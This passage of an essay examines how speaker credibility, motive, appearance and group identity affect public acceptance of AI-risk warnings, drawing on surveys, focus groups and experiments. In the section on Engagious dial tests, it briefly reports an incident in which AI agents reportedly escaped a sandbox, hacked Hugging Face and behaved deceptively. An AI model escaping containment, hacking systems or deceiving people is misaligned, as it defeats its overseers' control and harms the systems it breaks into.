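It would be more useful for her to find out which steps of the argument the experts disagree about. LeCun's claim that language models will not reach human-level intelligence is partly a prediction about what they will fail to do, so she can watch whether they end up doing it. When he compares AI with jet engines, he assumes that early failures will be small enough to learn from. Hinton fears that a sufficiently capable system might not allow a second attempt. She may not be able to settle that disagreement, but she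 can ask each of them what evidence would change his mind.

She can also ask which precautions would make sense under either view. Independent testing of new models could be vital if Hinton is right, and might seem a modest expense if LeCun is. LeCun would probably dispute that the expense is modest, because he has argued that regulating AI research would hold back open work and leave the technology in the hands of a few companies. But the costs of testing are easier to study than the probability of extinction, and people who have regulated medicines or aircraft know more about those costs than any of the three laureates.

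## Trustworthiness and what the speaker stands to gain

A used-car dealer usually knows more than the buyer about what is wrong with a car, but the buyer may not believe him, because he loses money by admitting faults. Perceived trustworthiness is how willing an audience thinks a speaker is to report honestly what they know, and an expert can lack it entirely. The nurse at the public meeting may accept that the head of an AI company understands its models far better than she does, but still wonder whether he would admit they were dangerous, or exaggerate the danger if that suited him.

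Psychologists distinguish between two kinds of bias that listeners may suspect in a speaker. A speaker with a knowledge bias is sincere but has seen mostly one side of a question, perhaps because of their career or friends. A safety researcher who has spent ten years among people who fear AI could have this bias. A speaker with a reporting bias knows more than they say and slants the message to please an audience or protect an income, like a company spokesman who has seen worrying test results and kept quiet.

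### Arguing against one's own interest

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview with either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The speaker argued for stronger courts in some versions and weaker courts in others. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, which would have helped him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

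The students could be persuaded by the criminal without thinking he was honest. Listeners try to work out why a speaker makes a claim. A criminal who asks for weaker courts may think they would be fairer, or he may want to stay out of prison, and listeners cannot tell which. If he asks for stronger courts, self-interest does not explain the request, so the most likely explanation is that he believes what he is saying. The psychologist Harold Kelley called the first inference discounting, because an obvious motive makes belief less necessary as an explanation. He called the second augmentation, because a speaker who argues against his own interest probably has a strong reason.

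Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested this reasoning in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). Students read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment. Some learned that his background or audience was environmentalist, and others that it was pro-business. He was more persuasive, and seemed less biased, when the speech went against what his background or audience had led students to expect. Students also doubted his sincerity when he was telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear, but they could think him sincere, though one-sided, when his own background explained the speech.

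A speaker can gain credibility without giving up any money if the audience expected them to hold the opposite view. People would probably listen more closely to a warning from an engineer known for mocking fears about AI than to the same warning from a campaigner who has given it for 20 years, even if the campaigner knew more.

The effect also depends on what the audience thinks is in the speaker's interest. When an AI company's chief executive warns about AI, a listener who assumes that frightening people is bad for business will hear an admission against the company's interest, while one who assumes that it attracts investors will hear an advertisement. Speakers can exploit this inference by making a small sacrifice to gain trust. For example, a waiter who steers diners away from one overpriced dish may find it easier to sell them an expensive wine.

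### Conduct that fits the advice

Audiences also compare what speakers say with how they live. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber ran two large online surveys for *Statements About Climate Researchers' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Credibility and the Impact of Their Advice* (2016). Participants read about a climate researcher who advised the public to use less energy, and the surveys varied how much energy this adviser used. A large carbon footprint greatly lowered the adviser's credibility and weakened participants' intentions to save energy. In a 2019 follow-up, Attari, Krantz and Weber found that the footprint also affected support for policies the adviser recommended, and that advisers who had since cut their energy use lost much less credibility.

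A scientist's heating bill is some evidence of whether the scientist believes the advice and whether ordinary people can follow it. Readers who became less willing to turn down their own heating may have reasoned that if an expert finds it too hard, they will too. Rejecting climate science because of the bill would be a mistake, since it is not evidence about the climate.

When the head of an AI company says that AI might kill everyone but keeps building it, listeners may naturally respond, "If you believed that, you would stop." The usual answer is that rivals would continue, so a company that stopped alone would lose its influence without making anyone safer. A politician who wants higher taxes can give a similar reason for not sending the government extra money. The company's answer is consistent, but it also permits exactly what the company wants to do. Listeners can learn more from choices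 that rivals' behaviour doesn't excuse, such as whether the company lobbies against safety laws that would bind it and its competitors equally.

The comparison with climate advice is weaker for other speakers. A researcher who uses a chatbot to prepare slides on the danger of future AI is not ignoring their own advice, because they have not asked anyone to give up chatbots.

### AI scientists

Americans regard AI scientists as nearly as competent as other scientists but considerably less trustworthy. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked national samples of adults to rate three fields on 13 items. The November 2023 survey of 1,538 people covered climate science, and the February 2025 survey of 1,716 people covered AI science and science in general. The table gives average scores for six of the items on a scale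 from 1 to 5. Higher scores are more favourable, so a low score for unintended consequences means people think the field causes them.

| Item | AI | Science in general | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Mistakes caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

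People rated AI scientists 0.26 points lower than scientists in general on competence and 0.59 points lower on trustworthiness, the largest gap on any item. However, they rated AI and climate science equally good at catching mistakes and saw slightly more personal benefit in AI. Scores for AI barely changed between 2024 and 2025, although many more people had begun to use it, so unfamiliarity alone probably doesn't explain the scores.

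The low scores for AI scientists may not carry over to those who warn about AI. The survey asked about AI scientists as a group, and many people probably picture those who build the technology, whom they might well trust less than those who warn about it. The lowest score, for unintended consequences, is close to what the AI risk argument would lead people to expect. Someone who fully accepted the researcher's warning at the public meeting would have good reason to give AI scientists a 1 on that item. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found the same worry in a later survey, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 2,519 adults they questioned in October 2025, 69.5% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes.

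Liberals and conservatives differ less in their views of AI scientists than in their views of climate scientists or scientists in general. In Walter and colleagues' surveys, liberals rated climate science 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and science in general 0.85 points higher, but the gap for AI in 2025 was 0.28. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, lead author Dror Walter described AI as not politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". A scientist who warns about AI may therefore meet less partisan suspicion than one who warns about the climate, though the surveys predate the 2026 public disputes over slowing AI down.

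### AI executives

Americans have much less trust in the people who run technology companies than in scientists. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports a November 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 33% of American adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey. Pew had earlier put confidence in scientists at 77%. In its October 2025 survey, only 28% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in elected officials (Pew Research Center, 2026), so a company head and a politician who debate AI risk may both face a doubtful audience.

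Young adults are even more suspicious. In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine industry figures to act responsibly on AI. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports that a majority distrusted each of them, from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has warned about AI more than most executives, was distrusted by 75%, the same share as Sundar Pichai of Alphabet. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports 70% for Elon Musk and 69% for Sam Altman of OpenAI.

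On these figures, giving warnings has not made Amodei more trusted than his rivals. But the shares who distrusted Nadella (65%) and trusted him (35%) add up to 100%, so no one was counted as unsure or as never having heard of him. If respondents had to choose, many may have answered "don't trust" only because they did not recognise a name, and Amodei's score could partly reflect how little known he was.

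People can distrust an executive's conduct and still believe his warning, as the students did with the criminal who wanted stronger courts. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Public First poll of 2,064 adults, conducted for Politico in September 2026. About half thought AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity believed what they were saying, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. The question was about sincerity, so the poll doesn't show how many people thought the leaders were right.

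Distrust of a company may increase support for regulating it. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and its makers are irresponsible has two reasons to want outside control. *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four Americans said tech firms were not doing enough to prevent harm, and more than half said slowing AI development would be good. A company head who warns of catastrophe could make people more likely to support a law and less willing to leave the matter to him.

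### The Engagious dial tests

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious tried using executives' warnings to persuade the public. It ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script, which lets researchers see which passages persuade them. They then discuss the script.

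The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies that make the technology, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't explain the difference. The script named the three men together, so we can't tell how people responded to each, or whether Musk's name helped with conservatives, as one might have expected after he spent heavily on Donald Trump's 2024 campaign.

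Between the two rounds, more details emerged about an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The August script replaced the three executives with this story, describing a model that escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect", because a danger that had sounded like conjecture in July now sounded real.

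It is tempting to read this as a contest that evidence won and speakers lost. The tests cannot show that, because Engagious removed the executives and added the break-in at the same time. The August script might have done better because the break-in was convincing, because the executives had been putting people off, or both. Separating these would take four scripts, given at random to different people:

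| | No account of the break-in | Account of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' warnings | July's approach | Not tested |
| No executives | Not tested | August's approach |

If the executives' names did no harm, adding them to the account of the break-in should not change its effect. The names might even help, because people who have just heard about an escape may be more willing to believe those who predicted one.

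Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not think applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored better. It also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have weakened an objection before anyone raised it. Participants in August brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and several episodes of *Star Trek*. People in a focus group also hear one another's answers, so one horrified participant can affect the rest. The firm's summary contains no scores or participant numbers, so the size of the "sizable" effect is unknown.

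The results on policy are harder to attribute to either the speakers or the break-in. In July, participants already supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe: government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own safety laws, and more say for citizens over data centres. Conservatives liked these better than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals in August doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government could enforce them competently, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". So although the executives' warnings failed to make conservatives worry about catastrophe, they may have had little effect on whether conservatives wanted the kill switch.

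Distrust can hurt optimistic claims about AI as well as alarming ones. In the tests, Engagious played a script promising that AI would transform health, food production and the economy, and many participants did not believe it.

### Are the warnings advertising?

A quarter of Americans see company heads' warnings about AI as marketing. The argument for this view is that company heads profit when people think AI is powerful, and a warning that AI could kill everyone makes it sound powerful, so they would have a reason to give the warning even if it were false. People who accept this argument conclude that company heads give the warning for that reason and that the public should discount it.

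It is largely true that the heads of AI companies profit when people think their products are powerful. Investors pay for what a company's future models might do, and a model that could overthrow humanity could presumably also do routine work such as accounting. But few industries sell their products by warning that they could cause a disaster. Aircraft manufacturers, for example, want customers to think their planes are powerful, but they do not advertise that one might crash into a city.

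Liu and colleagues' study gives some support to the idea that a warning makes AI sound more useful. Participants rated AI's usefulness higher after emotional criticism, although the critics were ordinary social media users. A warning can bring an AI company customers, but it can also bring lawsuits, safety rules and protests against data centres, and no one has shown which effect is larger.

Whether a company head's warning goes against their own interest probably depends on what they ask for. Saying "Our next model will be so capable that it frightens me" requires no sacrifice and could serve as advertising. By September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for slowing the development of advanced AI, which seems more contrary to their interests because a slowdown would delay the products their investors are paying for. A skeptic could reply that a slowdown suits whoever is ahead,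 and that licensing, which Altman recommended to the US Senate in 2023, favors large companies because they can afford it more easily than small ones. To judge whether a proposal is against the speaker's interest, listeners would need to know whether it binds the speaker's own company at least as tightly as its rivals.

Elon Musk and Sam Altman warned about AI before they helped found OpenAI at the end of 2015, which fits badly with the idea that they would give such warnings whether or not they were true. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Neither yet had an OpenAI model to advertise. A critic can answer that the fear became useful almost at once, since OpenAI recruited researchers and donors by promising to develop AI safely.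 But if Musk and Altman already held the view, that later motive does not explain why they came to hold it.

Showing that someone has a motive also doesn't prove that they acted on it. A surgeon who will earn money from an operation may still recommend it because the patient needs it. People often have mixed motives, and an executive may sincerely fear AI while noticing that saying so gets him invited to meet presidents. Showing that his purpose was purely commercial would require other evidence, such as private messages in which he dismissed the danger.

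Even if every other step were correct, "discount the warning" could mean two things. It could mean giving no weight to the company head's word, which would be reasonable, or taking the warning as a sign that there is no danger, which does not follow. If a man selling fire extinguishers says a building is on fire, the people inside should not simply take his word for it, but they should look for smoke. The same discount applies to reassurance, since an executive who calls the fears overblown also has products to sell. Once the nurse has set aside everything said by people with a stake in AI's success, she still has the arguments, the test results and the views of people without such a stake.

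### People who left

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. He also told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. Listeners who suspect that AI warnings are advertising have less reason to suspect his. His position was much closer to that of the criminal asking for stronger courts, because he no longer had a Google product to promote and was casting doubt on the value of the research that had made him famous.

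But his sacrifice was smaller than it looks. He was 75 and gave his age as another reason for leaving, so he did not give up decades of salary. He also gained a large audience. He did not leave to expose wrongdoing, since he said Google had acted very responsibly. His departure is good evidence that he meant what he said and had felt less free to say it as an employee, but it adds nothing to the evidence that AI is dangerous, because leaving did not change what he knew about neural networks.

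Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take back former employees' shares. A listener judging his sincerity should go by what he expected to lose, since he refused before he knew he could keep the shares.

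Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic, a rival. An engineer reading this could suspect that his criticism served his new employer. But he was describing how OpenAI had treated his own team, which he had seen for himself and which former colleagues could have contradicted. His statement was therefore evidence about the company's conduct in a way that a resignation alone is not.

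The number of resignations from AI companies is a poor guide to how many insiders are alarmed. The most worried employees are more likely to leave and speak publicly, while those who think the danger is under control have no reason to announce that they are staying. Some worried employees also stay because they think they can do more good inside. When someone does leave, the sacrifice is evidence only of sincerity. Members of doomsday sects have given away everything they owned because they believed predictions that turned out to be wrong.

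Experimenters could measure how much leaving a company adds to an executive's credibility by giving people the same warning from a serving executive, from one who had left with a fortune, and from one who had given up shares to speak. The reasoning behind Walster and colleagues' result suggests that people would find the last most believable. But the difference might be small among people who already think the serving executive is sincere, as about half of Americans do.

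### Who pays for a survey

Critics have raised a similar suspicion about research on AI risk. In January 2024, the group AI Impacts published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, half of whom put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected AI Impacts' funding had influenced the questions. The group had received money from Open Philanthropy, Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and that regards AI as a possible threat to human existence.

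Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, admitted that the charge of belonging to the movement was "probably hard to head off". But she said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. She also argued that it was worth having at least one survey of whether AI researchers were concerned.

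Here critics mostly suspect a knowledge bias. Funders who already fear AI have no obvious product to sell, but they may choose researchers who share their assumptions and write questions that reflect them. Anyone can read the questions, so critics can check them for bias directly. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that some questions told people to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Both objections concern the questions themselves, so they would be equally valid if a sceptic had paid for the survey.

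Another problem is who answered. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, so roughly 14% took part. Dietterich was among those who declined after reading the questions, and if many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates concern. In the extreme case, in which everyone who did not answer would have put the risk below 5%, the share at 5% or above would fall from half to about 7%:

(0.5 × 2,778) ÷ 20,000 ≈ 0.07

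Nobody thinks the non-respondents were all so unworried. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, for example, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. But the calculation shows how much the survey's result depends on people whose views are unknown, regardless of who paid for it.

If funding is a reason to doubt those who warn of extinction, it is also a reason to doubt the sceptics. Yann LeCun argued that fears of extinction were mistaken during his years as chief AI scientist at Meta, which had a great deal to lose from strict regulation. Neither LeCun's job nor Grace's funding from Open Philanthropy makes them wrong. A better check would be for the two camps to write a survey together, agree on the wording before seeing any answers, and pay researchers to reply so that more of them do.

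## Appearance, manner and belonging to the audience's group

The nurse at the public meeting sees the researcher before hearing them speak. An untidy jacket and thick glasses may help the researcher look the part, that is, match the audience's picture of a scientist. A smile suggests warmth, the impression that someone is friendly and means well. A badge from the nurse's own union shows a shared identity, meaning membership of a group the listener also belongs to, such as a party, religion or profession. An accent can also be a sign of shared identity.

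A speaker's appearance, manner and group membership are not evidence about whether AI is safe. A shared profession can still be a sensible reason to listen, since a nurse speaking to other nurses knows what worries them and has little to gain by misleading them.

### Looking like a scientist

In *A thin slice of science communication*, Gheorghiu, Callan and Skylark summarise their 2017 experiments with photographs of real scientists. People were more interested in the work of scientists who looked competent, moral and attractive. When judging who looked like a "good scientist", meaning one who does important, high-quality work, they also favoured competent and moral faces, but preferred less sociable and less attractive ones. An attractive researcher might therefore draw a bigger audience for a warning but seem less likely to have done the research well.

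The team also paired the faces with real science news stories. People rated research more highly when it seemed to come from a competent-looking scientist. The effect was quite small, even though the experiment used some of the most and least competent-looking faces. Faces influenced people's choice of stories more when they expected to watch a video than when they expected to read.

The follow-up used 100 science talks from the TED website, each 5 to 14 minutes long. One group of 73 students watched silent 30-second clips and rated each speaker's competence, morality, sociability or attractiveness. Another 300 people each watched five full talks and rated the research and the presentation. The first group's impressions were almost unrelated to the second group's ratings. The correlation with the perceived quality of the research was −0.05 for competence and 0.15 for attractiveness, and neither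 differed reliably from zero. The speakers' age, sex and ethnicity made no reliable difference either.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.28, where a trait accounts for about 8% of the differences between talks, so it could easily have missed a weaker one. Gheorghiu and colleagues suggest that a full talk gives viewers so much better information about the speaker that it overrides their first impression. Their viewers also sat alone in cubicles with headphones on, and probably paid closer attention than people do at home. If their explanation is right, a researcher's face should matter much more when someone is deciding whether to click on a video about AI than after they have watched it for ten minutes.

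### Warmth and charm

Hine, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *More than scientists*, found a stronger link between speakers' traits and viewers' responses. In the study, 581 American adults each watched six short videos in which climate scientists explained why climate change mattered to them personally. After each video, viewers rated how motivated they felt to act or find out more. Motivation, on a five-point scale, rose by 0.30 points for each extra point of the speaker's attractiveness and by about 0.07 points for every ten years of the speaker's age. It was 0.05 points higher for male speakers than for female speakers. These patterns were much the same among left-leaning and right-leaning viewers.

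On the "attractiveness" scale, viewers judged whether speakers were charming and likeable as well as good-looking and photogenic. Their answers were too closely related for the researchers to separate looks from personality.

Hine and colleagues report that the speaker and setting explained 21% of the variation in how the same viewer responded to different videos, while no set of measures of wording explained more than about 3%. But only 28% of all the variation in motivation was of this kind. The rest was between viewers, some of whom felt more motivated than others whatever they watched. As a share of all the variation, the speaker and setting therefore explained:

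0.21 × 0.28 ≈ 0.06, or about 6%

Even that may overstate the effect of charm, because the same people rated both the speaker and their own motivation. Someone moved by a message may find the speaker more likeable as a result. Gheorghiu and colleagues avoided this problem by having different people rate the speakers and the talks, which may be why they found so little effect. The climate videos were also much shorter, typically about a minute long, so viewers had less information on which to base their ratings.

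*Using selfies to challenge public stereotypes of scientists* describes an experiment in which scientists' Instagram selfies made them seem warmer and changed people's stereotypes of scientists. The posts combined smiling faces with captions about why the scientists did their work, so the selfies alone may not explain these effects. By contrast, *Testing how different narrative perspectives achieve communication objectives and goals* reports that putting scientists on screen in natural history videos did not significantly change how warm or competent viewers thought scientists in general were. An audience may therefore like a particular AI researcher without coming to like AI researchers in general any more than before.

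### Shared party, faith or profession

Most experiments on shared identity concern climate change, which divides Americans by party. In one, the political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs had people read an article containing false claims about climate change. Some also read a correction giving the scientific consensus, which the article credited to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians (The Monkey Cage, *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?*, 2018). According to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, Republicans were the most persuasive, whatever the reader's own party. Benegal told Michigan Public (2018) that corrections from scientists also worked on Republicans and independents, but that corrections from Republicans had larger effects.

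Shared identity can't be the whole explanation, because Republican politicians also did better with independents. They were arguing against their party's usual position, like the criminal who asked for stronger courts, and anyone can find that persuasive. For Republican readers, the experiment could not separate the effect of shared party from the effect of surprise.

The study also gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size. About a fifth of the 1,338 participants were Republicans, or roughly 67 in each of the four groups, enough to reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.5 or larger. In a pilot study, Republicans rated their belief in climate change at 6.4 out of 10 after the false claims alone, 7.2 after a correction from scientists and 7.6 after one from Republicans. The difference between the two corrections (d of about 0.18) could easily be due to chance, and the corrections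 were also worded differently.

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, gave 1,850 people an appeal about climate change that stressed either the environment or national security. The appeal came from Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military leaders or climate scientists, or had no source. Republicans were more likely to see climate change as a threat to the environment when the environmental appeal came from Republican leaders than when it had no source. When the same appeal came from Democratic leaders, Republicans became more likely to call climate change a hoax. When the security appeal came from Republican leaders, Republicans' belief that politics drives climate research fell by nearly one point on a seven-point scale.

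Attributing the security appeal to climate scientists, rather than to no source, lowered support for clean-energy laws and belief that the climate was changing in the sample as a whole. Military leaders raised belief in the threat to national security. A speaker may need to be an expert on the particular harm, so a general might be more convincing than a computer scientist on AI weapons. But Bolsen and colleagues compared four sources with no source on seven outcomes for each of two appeals, which makes 56 comparisons before any division by party. About three of those would reach the usual standard of significance by chance.

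Later work has not always found an advantage for speakers from the audience's own group. In *Are Conservative Spokespeople More Effective at Communicating About Climate Change to Conservatives?*, Holmes, Frantz and Petersen (2026) showed 575 conservatives slideshows that differed only in the stated politics of the person quoted (conservative, liberal or none). The speaker's politics made no significant difference to any outcome. With about 190 people in each condition, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3. However, Holmes and colleagues think readers may have overlooked the speaker's politics because the label was subtle.

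The most impressive result for messages aimed at conservatives comes from a month-long advertising campaign in two closely contested congressional districts. Grist reports that worry about global warming rose by 13 percentage points among Republicans who had seen the videos. The campaign tailored both its content and its speakers to conservatives and did not test the same words with a different speaker, so the speakers' effect cannot be separated from the content's. Tailoring the content alone may not be enough, since *Boomerangs versus Javelins* describes an experiment in which many Republicans became less supportive of climate action after reading arguments designed to persuade them.

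Shared faith did little to help Pope Francis persuade Catholics when he called for action on climate change in a 2015 encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's encyclical did not rally broad support for climate change* reports that people who knew about the letter were no more concerned about climate change than people who didn't. The underlying study, *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, found that knowing about the letter went with more concern among liberals and less among conservatives. Conservative Catholics, whose political allies disagreed with the Pope, rated him as less credible on the subject. These were surveys rather than experiments, and people who follow the news closely may be both more partisan and more likely to have heard of the letter. Even so, the surveys suggest that when listeners' loyalties to a speaker and a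 party conflict, they may side with the party and think less of the speaker.

There is less evidence on the speaker's profession. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Conservative Case for Climate Change Belief*, Brown (2020) gave climate sceptics arguments from either academics or practitioners, meaning people who knew the subject from their work. The practitioners were significantly more persuasive. Brown also cites a 2019 study by Hafner and colleagues in which people's choice of heating depended little on whether the advice came from a neighbour, a government agency, a utility company or an industry expert.

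Because AI is a less partisan issue than climate change, a Republican senator who warns about AI is less surprising than one who warns about the climate, and may gain less from the surprise.

### "Nerdy white men"

Some people who want AI risk to get more attention think the warnings come from too narrow a group. In an online discussion of one of Rethink Priorities' surveys, a commenter who described himself as a nerdy white man argued that people ask themselves whether "people like me" are concerned about AI. Since the warnings come mostly from nerdy white men, he said, others conclude that the issue is not for them, and the movement should find more varied speakers. His description of the current speakers is at least partly right, since Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky, Soares, Altman and Amodei, all men, are among the best-known people to have given the warning.

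Rethink Priorities replied that its surveys had found the opposite, with women more likely than men to support regulating AI, to support a pause in its development and to expect AI to do harm. It accepted that surveys on narrower questions might show other differences, and said an experiment comparing messengers would be fairly easy to run.

The reply refutes the simplest version of the claim, in which male speakers have left women less worried than men. It doesn't show that the speaker's sex makes no difference, because women might have been more worried to begin with. Suppose that, without any warnings, 60% of women and 50% of men would support a pause, and that male speakers raise support by 1 point among women and 6 points among men:

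| | Without warnings | After warnings from men |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 60% | 61% |
| Men | 50% | 56% |

In this invented case, women still support a pause more than men do, as in the surveys, even though the speakers hardly changed women's views. The survey results would be the same if women had responded to male speakers as favorably as men did. Comparing men with women also cannot show whether white speakers put off people of other races, or whether nerdy speakers put off people who aren't nerdy.

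The experiments on science videos give the claim little support. Male climate scientists motivated viewers slightly more than female ones, and the sex and ethnicity of the TED speakers made no reliable difference. But the study was a weak test of ethnicity, because 85 of the 100 TED speakers were white and it grouped all the others together. A nerdy appearance could even help once people are listening, if they expect a good scientist to look a little unsociable. Even if more varied speakers are no more persuasive than Hinton, they might reach people who would never click on a video of him.

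### The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky

Most arguments about who should speak for the movement eventually turn to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies them. He did not finish high school, has no degree, and sometimes wears a sparkly hat in public.

The dispute flared up after Yudkowsky accepted $10,000 to debate an anonymous opponent, billed as the director of an AI lab, on the podcast *Doom Debates*. The opponent interrupted, shouted and swore. Yudkowsky wore a steampunk outfit, a style that mixes Victorian dress with imaginary machinery. One critic, who also thinks AI could destroy humanity and credits Yudkowsky with helping to create the field of AI safety, then asked him to stop making public appearances and stick to writing. The critic argued that a speaker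 with impressive credentials and great charm could get away with odd clothes, but that Yudkowsky has neither. Opponents can use footage like this to dismiss him as an unqualified crank, which also hurts other people who warn about AI.

Yudkowsky has replied to such complaints that he might change if it ever looked like "the difference between death and life", but would "more likely simply withdraw from public view". The critic took this as the fatalism of a man who expects humanity to die and sees no point in protecting his reputation. It can also mean that he doubts his clothes make much difference, a claim that could be tested.

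Yudkowsky's defenders gave other answers. Some thought it wrong to police how anyone dresses, and pointed out that the video had only about 17,000 views. Another compared him with Richard Stallman, the programmer who founded the free software movement and is known for his eccentric manner. That movement also had respectable intellectuals who were public figures at the same time as Stallman. This defender argued that people who trust speakers in suits can listen to Hinton or Bengio, while Yudkowsky attracts unusual people who would find such speakers boring, and some of them go on to do important work.

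The comparison works only if audiences see more than one speaker. Someone whose only exposure to the AI risk argument is a photograph of a man in a sparkly hat may not look up Hinton. But the critic's proposal also has a drawback, since the people Yudkowsky recruits might not have followed anyone else.

Another defender suggested that polish now makes people distrust a speaker. In this view, people are tired of professionals trained to sell nonsense convincingly, so an oddly dressed man may at least seem to be speaking for himself. The defender admitted to having no proof, and experiments on delivery are mostly evidence against the idea: students rated polished lecturers as more effective, and listeners did not resist a persuasive voice. But those speakers had no reputation for slickness, so the idea is more plausible when comparing Yudkowsky with the head of an AI company, whom many people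 already distrust.

Critics of Yudkowsky often cite a poll on a Reddit forum devoted to the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, which asked whether people should take him seriously. Of 571 voters, 300 said no, or about 53%. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% margin of error would have been:

1.96 × √(0.525 × 0.475 ÷ 571) ≈ 0.04, or 4 percentage points

The true figure could then have been from about 48% to 57%, so the poll would not have established that a majority rejected him. The respondents were also followers of one podcaster who happened to see the question and chose to answer it, not a random sample.

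The poll has other problems that a bigger sample would not fix. It did not record why people voted no, so their reason could have been his clothes, his lack of a degree, his arguments or his conclusion. A defender thought that getting nearly half of the voters to take such an alarming claim seriously was a good achievement. Without the same poll on Hinton or Soares, nobody can say whether the result is good or bad. To find out whether his clothes do harm, researchers could film him giving the same talk in a suit and in the steampunk outfit, randomly assign people to watch one version, and ask them whether they believe the warning and what they think of him.

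Complaints about how Yudkowsky explains things are more specific than complaints about his appearance. In an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, he relied on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet people use contraception, so training an AI towards a goal does not guarantee that it will pursue that goal. Some listeners who agreed with him thought the analogy worked only for people who already think about evolution a lot. One listener's friend, a fan of Klein's, came away confused. Klein asked why developers could not keep correcting systems that already do roughly what people want, and several listeners felt that Yudkowsky answered with another analogy instead of a reason.

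Others thought he did better than in his earlier interviews. One found him much better in long conversations, where he has time to learn what the other person doesn't understand and choose an analogy that addresses it. If so, the format was part of the problem.

Analogies can help when the speaker has first explained the point they illustrate. Another participant in these debates described explaining AI risk to his father, who concluded that powerful tools were dangerous in the hands of people with different values. The son explained that the danger came from the AI's own goals, and added that someone building a highway over an anthill does not hate the ants. That helped, but if he had started with the analogy, his father might not have seen how it related to computers.

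### How reviewers treated the 2025 book

Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had the full argument in front of them, so they had less need than most people to judge it by its authors, but some did so more than others. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* devotes space to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and to two people it inspired. One ran the trading firm behind the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, and the other is an activist whose group faces accusations over several killings. Readers can learn nothing about AI from these people's behaviour. The review also calls the book's argument urgent but "not well developed", a criticism readers can check against the book.

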